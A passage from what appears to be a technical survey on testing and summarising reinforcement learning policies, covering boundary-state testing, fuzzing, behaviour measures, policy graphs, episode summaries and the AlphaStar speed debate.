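A mined rule can describe a coincidence. On the original attack schedule, Agent B restores the server every time its latest reading shows a compromise, because the attacks happen to land just before its scheduled restores. A mining program would find the rule "restore when the latest reading shows a compromise", which would apply in 10 of every 100 steps with 100% accuracy. Anyone reading that rule would think B was responding to attacks. Enforcing the rule on the same schedule would change nothing. If the attacks came one step later, enforcing it would raise B's return from −70 to −40 and reveal that B does not respond to attacks.

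LEGIBLE also relies on the reward to decide which rules are improvements. If the reward doesn't fully capture the goal, a sensible rule may lower the return, in which case the method will find no weakness. The CAGE 4 rule of restoring only compromised hosts would have failed this test, because it lowered KEEP's return.

### Starting where a wrong action is fatal

Most steps in an episode are forgiving, so a tester who samples them at random will spend a lot of time on decisions that hardly matter. Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the steps that do matter in the video game Super Mario Bros.:

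1. A search program tries one action after another. When Mario dies, it backs up and tries something else, until it finds a route to the end of the level.
2. The program marks the points on this reference route where it had also tried a way that led only to death.
3. The tester replays the route up to one of these points, then hands control to the policy for 40 steps. If Mario dies, the policy fails the test.
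4. The tester repeats this ten times, since the game and the policy may both involve chance.

The marked points are boundary states. To define them, Tappler and colleagues first define a bad state as one from which every policy is certain to end in failure. Let $S_B$ be the set of bad states. A state $s$ is a boundary state if

$$s \notin S_B \quad\text{and}\quad P(s' \mid s, a) > 0 \ \text{ for some action } a \text{ and some } s' \in S_B$$

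There is still a chance of escape, but at least one action could remove it. Because an action can have several outcomes, the search has to try each action more than once. To see an outcome of probability $p$ at least once with confidence $c$, it needs about $\log(1-c)/\log(1-p)$ attempts, which is 22 for $p$ = 0.1 and $c$ = 90%.

Every agent failed some of the tests. An agent that could only run and jump to the right failed 10% of the time, while the agent with the most moves failed about 38% of the time. It failed least often at the early boundary states, which it had explored most in training. Tests that began a few steps before or after a boundary state found failures that tests at the exact point had missed. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training took several days on a computing cluster.

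Agents with higher average returns generally failed less often. The correlation between average return and failure rate was −0.7 across agents and stages of training. But among the agents with little training, the safest had the lowest average return.

The method needs a simulator that the tester can rewind and a task that a search program can solve. Hospital records offer neither.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing can find failures without a reference route. A program alters inputs at random, keeps the promising ones and alters them again. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) applies this method to learned policies. It favours starting situations where a small change greatly affects the return, and those that lead the policy through unfamiliar states.

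*Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) confirmed that MDPFuzz finds faults, but advised against using its coverage model, which looks for unfamiliar states. It also found that the original code had bugs and used settings that differed from the published ones.

Return is a poor guide for this kind of search when the policy is already good. In Cart Pole, every successful episode earns the same reward, so return doesn't distinguish a near failure from an easy success. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead start with the hardest versions of the task, such as a pole that is already moving fast, and place each new test far from earlier ones. This reduced testing effort by more than half compared with random testing. Some policies' failures formed solid blocks among the hard cases, while other policies' failures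 were isolated points that only evenly spread tests were likely to find.

Simulator runs can be slow, so testers also train models to predict which ones will fail. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on the agent's training records to predict how an episode would unfold, then runs only the most promising candidates in the simulator. With the same number of simulator runs, it found 29% more new failures than the best alternative in a parking task, 22% more with a simulated humanoid and 79% more in a driving task.

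Xu and colleagues also warn that old training records can be out of date. When they reran 4,547 parking situations with the finished agent, 71 of the recorded failures, more than half, became passes, and 20 recorded passes became failures. A tester who relied on the records would have reported those 71 as current faults when the finished agent no longer had them. The researchers also excluded failures that were already in the records, because a search that starts from known failures can simply return them.

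These searches find a starting situation from which the episode ends badly, but they don't show which decision, if any, was bad. To find out, a tester can rewind the failed episode one step at a time and try other actions. The last step from which another action still leads to success is a good place to look for the bad decision.

### Tests for more than one policy

A fuzzer aimed at one policy produces tests that suit that policy. Developers usually train several, though, and retrain them later, so they would save effort if the tests were reusable. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, select tests by running each candidate on a group of $m$ policies. Let $O(x, \pi_j)$ be 1 if policy $j$ fails test $x$ and 0 if it passes. The test's difficulty is

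$$d(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{m}\displaystyle\sum_{j=1}^{m} O(x, \pi_j) & \text{if at least one policy passes} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{if none does} \end{cases}$$

A test that 12 of 15 policies fail has a difficulty of 0.8, but a test that all 15 fail scores 0 because it may be impossible. The program sorts tests by how differently the policies respond and by the policies' confidence, then keeps only the hardest test of each type so that the suite stays varied.

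The researchers trained over 100 policies for each of four small Atari-style games. A policy failed a test if it lost within ten steps. They used MDPFuzz to find tests that the best policy in each game failed, kept those that at least one other policy could pass, and ran 20 other strong policies on them. These policies failed 88% of the tests in Space Invaders but only 24% in Breakout, so most of the weaknesses found in Breakout were specific to the original policy. Selecting tests with 15 policies instead of one raised the failure rates by roughly 5 to 17 percentage points.

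A reusable suite is most helpful early on, when it can reveal common weaknesses before anyone spends resources on a search aimed at the final policy. It can't replace that search, because a policy tuned to pass a fixed suite could still fail on slight variants of the tests. KataGo, for example, learned to survive the original ring attack but still lost to a slight variant.

### Which situations to test

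Situations from the policy's own episodes are the most relevant. Testers can sample them at random to estimate how often the policy makes a questionable decision in normal use. But they include only conditions the simulator produced. For example, all of Agent B's episodes on the original schedule contain the coincidence that makes it look responsive.

Situations near failure reveal more faults per test, but their failure rates don't carry over to normal use. The Mario agent that failed 38% of its boundary tests would not necessarily die in 38% of its games, because the search program chose the route, which the agent might never take. To estimate a rate for normal use, the tester would need to know how often the agent reaches each boundary state on its own.

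Situations the policy has never encountered are the best check on whether it has learned something general. Knott and colleagues' agents had trouble when kitchen counters held unusual numbers of objects, which could easily happen with a careless human partner. But invented situations can be impossible. A tester would learn nothing useful about the agent's purchases from a Tug-of-War map with immortals but no building to produce them.

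A reasonable test set draws on all of these, with separate results for each. A single pooled pass rate would have the same weakness as average return, because adding easy situations would raise it. Subject-matter experts can help most with the unfamiliar situations, because they know which ones are rare and which can't happen.

### Faults and unwinnable situations

A failed test shows a fault only if the policy could have done better, which isn't true of many automatically generated situations. In Betten and colleagues' experiments, 89% of the MDPFuzz tests in Seaquest could be passed by at least one of the policies they tried, compared with only 38% in Space Invaders. The remaining 62% of the Space Invaders tests may include some that are winnable, but the researchers suspect that many are impossible.

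The same problem affects tests with hostile partners. Knott and colleagues decided against searching for the worst possible partner in Overcooked, because that partner could stand at the delivery point and stop anyone from serving soup.

One success by another policy, a search program or a person shows that a situation can be won, but the winner may have been lucky. Suppose an attacker is equally likely to strike either of two servers, and the defender can protect only one. Betten and colleagues fix the random events in each test so that they can repeat it exactly. If the attack is fixed on the left server, a defender that guards the left passes and one that guards the right fails, although neither made a better decision. Boundary states have a similar weakness, since by definition they offer some chance of escape, but that chance might be one in a hundred.

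The remedy is to run the same situation many times with different random events and compare success rates:

$$\text{shortfall}(s) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} p_{\pi'}(s) - p_{\pi}(s)$$

Here $p_{\pi}(s)$ is the probability that the tested policy succeeds from situation $s$, and $\Pi$ is the set of alternatives the tester has tried. In the example with two servers, every defender succeeds half the time, so the shortfall is zero. If the policy saves the server in 60 of 100 runs and another defender saves it in 90, the policy is clearly at fault. If they succeed in 6 and 9 of 10 runs, the difference could be luck. When there are many alternatives, the tester needs to evaluate the best one on a fresh batch of runs, just as with a policy chosen for its high score.

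The alternatives must also be chosen using only the information available to the policy. A search program with access to which hosts are compromised will find ways to save the network that no defender could have known to try. These show that the situation was winnable in principle, and perhaps that the network needs better sensors, but not that the policy chose badly.

A policy that fails in an unwinnable situation may still have made a mistake earlier. If the tester created the situation, the tester learns nothing about the policy from the failure. If the policy got there by itself, the tester should go back through the episode to the last point where another defender, with the same readings, would usually have succeeded.

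## Measuring and summarising overall strategy

A policy can pass every test of single decisions and still behave in a way that nobody wants. Rachum and colleagues describe a music service whose agent works well, except that it answers 10% of requests with the same song, *The Final Countdown* by Europe. The song is a fine answer to any one request, so a reviewer who checked answers one at a time would find no mistakes. The reviewer would have to count answers over many requests to see that the agent plays the song too often.

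### Behaviour measures

A behaviour measure turns a pattern like this into a number. Rachum and colleagues define it as any function

$$m : \Pi \to \mathbb{R}$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of possible policies. The function takes a whole policy and returns one number, which is larger the more strongly the policy shows the behaviour. For the music service, $m(\pi)$ could be the average probability of playing the song, which is 0.1. The habit has all four properties that they require of a behaviour, with a scope limited to one song.

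Most of their examples have the form

$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[g(\pi(\cdot \mid o))\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a fixed collection of observations, either taken from recorded episodes or made up, and $g$ turns the policy's action probabilities into a score. The evaluator feeds each observation to the policy and averages the scores. This is quick because no simulator has to run, and it adds no random variation from episode to episode.

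| System | Behaviour | What the measure averages |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Tailgating | Probability of not slowing down when close behind another vehicle |
| Robot | Jerkiness | Squared change in the chosen movement from one observation to the next |
| Recommender | Popularity bias | Total probability of recommending one of the most popular items |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Reciprocity | Probability of copying the other player's last move |

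A measure's name can be misleading. For example, a car that always changes lanes when it catches up with a slower vehicle would get the maximum score for tailgating, because it never slows down. Developers can catch such mistakes by trying a measure on simple policies whose behaviour they already know.

One candidate measure of overall strategy is the share of a defender's restores made with no alert, meaning that both of its readings are clean. Of the two invented network defenders, Agent A never restores without an alert, while Agent B does so in 10 of its 20 restores, or 50%. (In the CAGE 4 audit, the comparable figure for KEEP was about 28%.) But the share also depends on the attacker. If the attacker struck at steps 4, 9, 14 and so on, all of B's restores would follow an alert, and the share would drop to zero even though B's policy was the same.

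A measure with fixed observations avoids this problem. The evaluator takes one pair of readings that both show a compromise and one pair that are both clean, combines each with every step number $k$, and compares the chances of a restore:

$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{k}\big[\pi(\text{restore} \mid \text{compromised}, k) - \pi(\text{restore} \mid \text{clean}, k)\big]$$

| Defender | Restores with no alert, original schedule | Chance of restoring when compromised | Chance of restoring when clean | $m(\pi)$ |
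|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent B | 50% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Restores at every step | 80% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A score of 0 means that the readings make no difference on average, whatever the attacker does. A defender that restored only clean servers would score −1. The collection has no pair where one reading is clean and the other isn't, so the measure can't show whether A is right to wait for a second bad reading.

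Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the observations is the hard part. Suppose a measure of overtaking uses the probability of moving left when the car ahead is 20 metres away. A policy that moves left at 10 metres instead will score low, even if it overtakes just as often. A policy may also respond arbitrarily to observations it never encounters in practice, so its score on them would mean little. Overtaking also takes a sequence of actions, which a good measure has to combine. Rachum and colleagues suggest remedies from other research but have not tested them.

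### Tendencies and outcomes

Behaviour measures in this sense leave out consequences. The probability that a car accelerates towards a nearby vehicle is a behaviour measure, but the number of crashes is an outcome measure, which also depends on the other drivers and luck. The ground-truth score for network defenders is also an outcome measure because it counts compromised hosts.

Rachum and colleagues trained an agent to drive on a simulated four-lane highway with 50 other vehicles. The agent gained reward for driving fast and keeping right, and lost reward for crashing. Over the first 4 million steps it learned to slow down and keep right, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85. It then learned to speed up and crashed more often, but it gained more reward from the extra speed than it lost from the extra crashes. A developer who watched only the return would therefore have seen an improvement.

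To measure the tendency behind the crashes, they picked six situations in which the agent had changed lanes or accelerated and crashed two steps later, then averaged the probability that it would take the same action again. Six hand-picked situations are enough to demonstrate the idea but not to estimate how dangerous the policy is.

Ranking agents by their tendencies can even give the opposite order to ranking them by outcomes. In *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022) built a combat task in StarCraft II where the agent has to destroy the enemy's command centre. Obstacles may block the direct route. The agent can first capture one of two other buildings to gain reinforcements. The more valuable one, the Starport, provides aircraft that the enemy can't shoot down. The researchers compared an expert program with hand-written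 rules, a learned agent and an agent that acted at random, across 1,000 episodes each. An agent can give different orders to different types of unit at once, so the shares of time add up to more than 100%.

| Measure | Expert | Learned | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time advancing towards the command centre | 8% | 28% | 14% |
| Time with units ordered to do nothing | 60% | 63% | 68% |
| Time with units ordered to attack a chosen type of enemy | 36% | 64% | 69% |
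| Time with units ordered to move and fight on the way | 40% | 79% | 67% |
| Time with units ordered to move and ignore enemies | 0% | 68% | 69% |
| Episodes in which the agent destroyed the command centre | 52% | 13% | 4% |
| Episodes in which the agent lost all its units | 19% | 24% | 63% |

The learned agent spent more than three times as long as the expert advancing on the command centre, but destroyed it only a quarter as often. Time spent advancing would therefore be a bad measure of how well an agent pursues the objective. The outcomes show that the learned agent usually failed, but not that it kept advancing without pressing the attack.

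### Plots of actions

Before defining any measure, an evaluator can simply plot what the agent did. An action-frequency plot shows how often the agent took each action, and an action-sequence plot shows which action it took at each step. Tholl, El Mezouar and Al Mallah (2026), in *CybORGView*, present a web tool that draws both for agents trained in CAGE 2, the simulated company network. It has three levels of detail:

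- **Run:** the total reward of each training episode, which can reveal unstable training.
- **Episode:** the defender's actions in order, and a pie chart of how often it took each one.
- **Step:** the attacker's and defender's actions, with one diagram of the network as the defender perceives it and another of its true state.

The pie chart helps to spot a policy that has collapsed into one or two actions, but it doesn't show the order of the actions or the situations in which the agent took them. Very different strategies can therefore produce similar charts. In StarCraft, the learned agent gave the four kinds of command about as often as the random agent did, but it lost all its units in 24% of episodes, compared with 63% for the random agent.

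The sequence plot keeps the order, but Agents A and B would still look alike on the original attack schedule. The step view distinguishes them because it would show B restoring a server at step 10 that was clean and looked clean. It can also help explain a bad action, since the defender may have chosen sensibly based on wrong or missing information if the two diagrams differ, but not if they match.

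The tool shows one chosen episode at a time, so users have to compare attack schedules themselves. It also shows episodes from training, when the policy was still changing, so the early ones are not a reliable guide to the finished policy. It stores the true state once per step, so a compromise that begins and ends within a step may not appear.

Tholl and colleagues argue that the tool lets developers diagnose problems quickly and makes agents easier to trust, but they don't test either claim in their paper. They report no experiment with users and no example of a fault found with the tool. They used it only with the CybORG simulator, on which CAGE 2 runs. The tool supports two learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, and works only after training has finished.

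### Grouping episodes and describing them in logic

Nobody can study 1,000 plots closely, so researchers have tried to extract strategies automatically. In the StarCraft study, Sequeira and colleagues did it in four stages:

1. A program translates each step of an episode into features that people understand, such as "enemy units are defending the Starport". The researchers chose 51 features by hand.
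2. It converts each episode into a list of numbers that reflect which conditions held and which actions tended to follow which others.
3. It groups episodes with similar lists. A standard score for how compact and well separated the groups are determines how many groups there should be.
4. For each group, it searches for statements in temporal logic, a formal language for claims about time, with operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until".

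One template for these statements is "at some point condition *C* holds, and from the next step the agent does *A* for *d* steps". Another is "the agent does *A* until it achieves goal *G*". The researchers relaxed the logic so that the agent needs to do *A* for only a minimum share of the time, such as 90%, because otherwise a single odd action would make a statement false.

Many true statements are uninteresting because they would hold for any agent. The program therefore compares the share of the group's episodes in which a statement is true, $p$, with the share for the random agent, $q$. If $p \ge q$, the statement's score is

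$$D = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

and otherwise it is zero. For example, one group of the expert's episodes had no enemy Starport at some point in 72% of cases, compared with 54% for the random agent, which gives a score of only 0.07. In 44% of the group's episodes, the ground units then did nothing for 200 steps, which the random agent almost never did. That statement scores 1.76. The comparison has a cost, though: if an agent has a bad habit that a random agent shows just as often, the habit scores zero and the method passes over it.

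The expert is a good check on the method because its rules are known. The program sorted 900 of the expert's episodes into four groups of similar size. In one group, the expert always obtained aircraft and then attacked the command centre with them while its ground units stayed still, exactly as its rules prescribe. In another it mostly waited, and in a third it attacked along the open central route.

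The evidence is weaker for another of the expert's rules, which is to compare the strength of the two forces before attacking. The program found statements linking relative strength to the choice of target, but they were true in only 2–3% of the episodes in their group.

The program sorted the learned agent's episodes into four groups. In the largest, with 535 episodes, the units mostly wandered around the middle of the map and avoided the enemy. In the second, with 158, the agent captured the Starport and attacked with aircraft, much like the expert. In the third, with 205, it lost all its units while attacking one of the side buildings. The last group had only two episodes. An average return would have combined a workable plan and two kinds of failure into a single number.

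The paper seems to have swapped the results for the last two groups, which contain 205 episodes and two episodes, so its statements about them need care. Every rate listed for the larger group is 50% or 100%, as two episodes would give, while the rates listed for the smaller group include 96% and 85%, which two episodes can't produce. If the results were swapped, the tactic of destroying a side building and then attacking the command centre's defenders comes from two episodes rather than the 205 that the paper reports.

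### Policy graphs

A policy graph summarises an agent's behaviour. Each node is a simplified situation, and each link records how often the agent took a particular action there and which situation followed. For an agent that balances a pole, people can use the graph to answer questions such as "What will the agent do when the pole is falling left?" or "When does it push right?"

In *Applying and Verifying an Explainability*, Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao tested whether such answers describe the real policy. They used Cart Pole, the pole-balancing task, and described each situation with ten hand-written properties, such as "pole falling left" or "cart near the middle". They ran each trained agent for 2,000 episodes to fill in the graph, then built a second agent that looked up the current situation in the graph and took the most common action recorded for it.

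The second agent often dropped the pole or ran off the track. The researchers traced this to the list of properties, which could not describe a pole that leans but stays stable because the cart is moving. They added two properties, and the graph-based agent improved sharply. Reviewers reading the graph's answers could easily have missed the gap, since the answers sounded sensible.

The final comparison covered 105 agents with different amounts of training. An episode counted as a success if the pole stayed up for 200 steps.

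| Who chose the actions | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| The original policy | 78.65% |
| The policy graph | 78.16% |
| Either of the two, at random at each step | 72.95% |
| The original policy or a random action, at random at each step | 5.54% |

Although the graph looks almost perfect on these results, its cart movements had a correlation of only 0.26 with the original policy's in the same starting situations. The pole's motion was more similar, with a correlation of 0.55. The graph achieved the same outcome with different actions, and Climent and colleagues conclude that it gives a rough account of the general strategy but may not explain individual episodes.

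The overall success rates also hide differences between stages of training. For agents trained for 10,000 to 40,000 steps, the graph succeeded more often than the policies it was supposed to describe. Since the overall rates are nearly equal, the graph must have done worse than the policies trained for longer. A description that outperforms the policy is a problem for an evaluator because it leaves out some of the policy's faults.

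### Rules learned from examples

Inductive logic programming learns short if-then rules from examples. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to pairs of warehouse robots that fetch shelves and deliver them to a goal. Each example records what a robot observed and did. The software looks for the shortest set of rules that fits the examples, using features that people have defined. Under one learned rule, a robot carrying nothing moves forward when a shelf ready for delivery is at most one cell to the north.

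To check the rules against the policy, the researchers calculate an activation rate for each action $a$:

$$\alpha(a) = \frac{\text{times the agent took } a \text{ and the rules called for } a}{\text{times the agent took } a}$$

For the warehouse robots, the rate for the whole rule set rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. That is low, since guessing at random among the four actions would match about 25% of the time, although a guesser always names an action while the rules sometimes don't apply. The rules are easy to read and look sensible, but they don't capture most of what the robots did.

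A rule can also have a high activation rate without describing the agent's behaviour well. The rule "always move forward" would score 100% for moving forward, because the rate doesn't count the times when the rule applies but the agent does something else. Evaluators should therefore also check how often the agent follows a rule when its conditions hold.

Rates for separate actions are more informative than the total. The rules for picking up and putting down shelves matched the robots' behaviour increasingly well during training, while those for movement hardly improved. Veronese and colleagues suggest that movement is harder to capture in rules because robots can reach the same place by different turns. When the researchers tested the rules in a larger warehouse, with 80 shelves instead of 32, the match generally fell, but the rules for picking up and putting down shelves still matched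 fairly well.

They also compared rules learned at different stages of training and found that the rules kept changing after the return had levelled off. They infer that the policies were still changing too. This is plausible, and if true, a developer can't assume that a strategy has settled just because the return has. But when rules fit this loosely, some of the change may come from the rule-learning software rather than the robots' policies.

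In a second task, two agents guard a target while a third tries to reach it. The two guards' rules differed nearly as much from each other as from the intruder's, although the guards shared a goal. The researchers think the guards learned to cover different places. In this task, a large difference between policies may be a sign of good teamwork.

### Agreement and performance

Two ways to check a description of a policy are to measure how often it predicts the policy's actions and to run it as a policy itself. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) does both. The software divides each feature into levels such as "low" and "high", groups the situations in which the agent takes an action, and describes the common ones in sentences. It then converts the sentences back into rules that a computer can run.

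In Cart Pole, rules with two levels per feature agreed with 73% of the policy's actions on average but earned only 17% of the highest reward recorded for the task. Differing on about a quarter of the actions was enough to make the rules fail at balancing the pole. Using more levels helped, and with five or six, the rules agreed with about 80% of actions across four tasks.

One of the tasks comes from the telecoms company Ericsson, where several of the researchers work. The agent tilts the antennas of seven simulated base stations to give 10,000 users a strong, clear signal.

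| Description of the antenna policy | Agreement with the policy | Total reward when run |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, two levels | 72.0% | 10.54 |
| New method, two levels | 70.4% | 10.88 |
| New method, six levels | 78.9% | 9.94 |
| New method, six levels, adjusted for agreement | 80.2% | 10.10 |
| The original policy | – | 11.08 |

The two descriptions that agreed most with the policy earned the least reward. This may be chance, since there were only four descriptions and the differences in reward were small, but it shows that neither check can substitute for the other. High reward matters to someone who wants to replace the neural network with readable rules, while someone deciding whether to deploy the network needs a description that matches what it does, including its mistakes.

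Descriptions with high agreement can still leave out the most important situations. Terra and colleagues got the best match when they kept only the most common 70% of situations in each group, because rare ones made the descriptions less accurate overall. This is reasonable for describing typical behaviour, but the dropped situations are likely to include rare disasters.

### Choosing episodes to show people

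A policy summary takes a different approach and shows people a few moments from the agent's episodes. Someone has to choose the moments, and random choice will mostly produce uneventful ones. HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, chooses moments when the agent's decision seems to matter. As Climent and colleagues describe it, the importance of a state is the difference between the agent's value estimates for the best and worst available actions:

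$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the agent's expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following its usual policy. The method shows short clips around the states where $Q$ differs most between actions. It leaves out states where every action leads to roughly the same result.

Three invented situations for a network defender show that the ranking is only as good as the agent's own estimates. The defender picks whichever action it expects to be better.

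| Situation | Expected return: restore | Expected return: wait | Estimated importance | True importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A break-in that the agent recognises | −12 | −40 | 28 | 28 |
| A break-in that the agent takes for normal activity | −12 | −11.5 | 0.5 | 28 |
| Normal activity that the agent takes for a break-in | −12 | −40 | 28 | 1 |

In the second situation, the agent confidently leaves an intruder on the network. The summary omits this moment because the agent estimates that little is at stake, even though a reviewer most needs to see it. The summary includes the third situation, but the clip shows a prompt restore, which may impress a viewer who doesn't know that the alarm was false.

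An evaluator can look for such blind spots by comparing the agent's estimates with what happened afterwards. If the defender estimated a return of −11.5 and got −40, the cause may be a blind spot or just bad luck, so the evaluator should look for situations where this happens repeatedly.

The worst action can also distort the ranking. An agent with 145 possible actions nearly always has a terrible one available, so the difference between the best and worst actions may be large even when the choice among sensible actions hardly matters. A related method by Huang and colleagues instead looks for states where a random action would be much worse than the best one, which reduces the influence of a single terrible option. Both methods need a value for every action, which PPO policies don't provide, so the evaluator would have to estimate these values separately.

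Ranking moments by importance alone also tends to produce repetitive summaries. Neighbouring steps have similar values, and the same danger may recur in hundreds of episodes, so the top ten moments could all show the same thing. A diversity rule reduces this repetition by skipping any moment that is too similar to one already chosen. However, the summary then no longer reflects how often a fault occurs, because a fault found in 300 episodes may get a single clip, the same as a fault found in only one.

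### Searching for varied demonstrations

HIGHLIGHTS can select only from existing episodes. REACT, the method in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025), generates new ones by changing where the agent starts. It uses an evolutionary algorithm that begins with ten random starting positions, runs the policy from each, combines and alters the most useful positions, and repeats this for 40 generations.

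An episode scores higher if its path is far from the paths already in the collection. It also scores higher if it differs from the others in how much ground it covers or in how certain the agent is, measured as the average probability the policy gave to the actions the agent took. In one experiment, an agent had learned to cross a small grid from a single starting position. REACT found other starting positions from which the agent stood still, and random starts did not always reveal these.

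The researchers score each set of episodes with a number they call fidelity. The name is misleading because the number measures how widely the returns vary, not how faithfully the episodes represent the policy. If a policy succeeds from 99% of starting positions, a set with five successes and five failures will score higher than a set with ten successes, although the second set is closer to what usually happens. Scores from different tasks are not comparable.

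| Policy | Score, random starts | Score, REACT |
|---|---|---|
| Empty grid, training stopped early | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Grid with holes | 1.5 | Just over 2 |
| Robot arm, 50,000 training steps | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Robot arm, 100,000 training steps | 1.5 | About 1.5 |
| Robot arm, 150,000 training steps | 0.17 | About 0.17 |

REACT found more varied episodes than random starts did for the partly trained policies, but not for the two more mature robot-arm policies. By 150,000 training steps, the arm reached its target from almost anywhere, so there was little variety to find. Policies being considered for deployment are more like the mature ones. They may still have rare faults, and the experiment doesn't show whether REACT would find them.

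REACT can also miss mistakes that a policy makes with high certainty. If one episode contains a wrong action and another a right action, but both have equally high certainty and follow similar paths, REACT treats one as a near-copy of the other and may drop it. REACT also changes only the starting position, so it can't show how a network defender would respond to a new kind of attacker.

Altmann and colleagues did not test their demonstrations on people, although some other researchers have tested summaries that way. Rachum and colleagues describe ASQ-IT, which lets viewers ask for episodes that match a description, but viewers have to know what to ask for.

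A summary of a few clips can't reliably show how often something happens. In 1,000 of the music service's answers, *The Final Countdown* would appear about 100 times. If someone picked five answers at random, there would be about an 8% chance of it appearing at least twice.

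## Why sound steps need not make a sound strategy

As the music service shows, good decisions do not guarantee a good strategy. A good strategy does not guarantee good decisions either. That leaves four combinations:

| Single decisions | Overall strategy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Agent A restores the server after two bad readings and otherwise leaves it alone |
| Good | Bad | A defender restores a server only when an alert justifies it, but keeps the server offline for half the day |
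| Bad | Good | A StarCraft agent builds the stronger economy and wins, although it sometimes traps its own units behind a badly placed building |
| Bad | Bad | Agent B restores clean servers, ignores compromised ones and follows a timetable |

In an invented example of how the second defender goes wrong, an intruder gets into the server every hour through the same security hole and sets off an alert each time. The defender responds to each alert by restoring the server, which takes it offline for 30 minutes. Over a day, the 24 restores add up to 12 hours offline. Patching the hole instead would take the server offline for two hours but keep the intruder out for good.

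A reviewer who looks at one alert will probably approve the restore, because the alert is genuine, the restore removes the intruder, and 30 minutes offline is better than two hours. The reviewer would see the fault only by adding up the time spent offline over the whole day.

### AlphaStar and the dispute over speed

A good result can also hide a weakness at one of the two levels. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft II players, TLO and MaNa, by five games to nil each. Critics suspected that it had won by controlling its units faster than any human could, not by planning better.

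In 2019, DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had beaten the StarCraft II professionals MaNa and TLO through better decisions, both in overall strategy and in control of units, rather than through speed. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. Five days after announcing the result, DeepMind added that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

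Those bursts matter because a few seconds of combat can decide a game. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) compared the busiest five-second periods in the replays.

| Five-second peak | Actions per minute |
|---|---|
| MaNa, second game, at any time | 615 |
| AlphaStar, second game, at any time | 495 |
| Professionals in combat, usual range | 200–350 |
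| Lowest combat peak for a winning professional | 215 |
| Lowest combat peak with which AlphaStar beat MaNa | Just under 500 |

MaNa reached his peak speed early in the game, when he was switching between groups of units without giving them orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, where its commands were precise and none were wasted. Korzekwa concluded that speed was probably why AlphaStar won, but warned that the comparison was hard to make. It used only 15 replays of professional matches, and Korzekwa, who is not an expert player, judged by eye which actions counted as combat.

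MaNa beat AlphaStar in a later game in January 2019 by exploiting an obvious failure in how it managed its units. But this version had trained for only seven days and had to move a camera around the map, whereas the earlier versions could see all of it at once. The loss could have been due to either difference, or to a flaw that the earlier versions also had.

A better test is to limit the agent's speed and see whether it still wins. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues did this with a new version later in 2019, as they report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The new version used an in-game camera view and could take at most 22 different actions in any five seconds, or 264 per minute. It ranked above 99.8% of active human players. A program can therefore play very well without superhuman speed, but the result doesn't settle why the earlier version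 won its 2018 matches, because the new version had also trained for much longer.

In smaller experiments on one map, raising the speed limit made the agents weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents may have spent their training refining unit control instead of learning varied strategies. If so, fast execution can keep an agent from learning a better strategy as well as hide a weak one.

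The online games show that an agent can make odd moves and still win. Players posted replays of opponents they believed to be AlphaStar, and Korzekwa saw these opponents trap themselves in their own base with buildings and crowd their units into dangerous bottlenecks. Early on, the suspected accounts won about 90–95% of their games. They also tended to stick with tactics that weren't working, so their strategy had faults too.

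Whether winning by speed is a fault depends on the intended behaviour. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) relays an argument that an agent meant to help with real problems should find strategies that exploit its advantages. This argument is reasonable if the owner only wants to win, but less persuasive if the owner takes the wins as evidence of planning skill that will carry over to tasks where speed doesn't help.

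### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent errs on 1% of its steps, and each error is independent of the others. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the chance of completing $T$ steps without error is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^T$$

If an agent has a 99% chance of making the right decision at each step, and its errors are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps without error is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Over the 500 steps of a CAGE 4 episode, the chance is less than 1%. To complete 100 steps without error 95% of the time, the agent could err only about once in 1,950 steps.

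Real errors are rarely independent, and the error rate alone is a poor guide to whole episodes. An agent that errs on 1% of steps in 100-step episodes could make exactly one error in every episode, leaving none error-free, or get every step wrong in one episode out of 100, leaving 99% error-free.

Errors also matter more when they lead to further errors. An early mistake can take the agent into situations it has rarely or never seen, where it is more likely to make another. The standard analysis comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a learner that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert reaches. If the task lasts $T$ steps and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the learner's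 total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\varepsilon$. At each step the learner has a chance $\varepsilon$ of making a mistake, which may lead it to get up to $T$ steps wrong.

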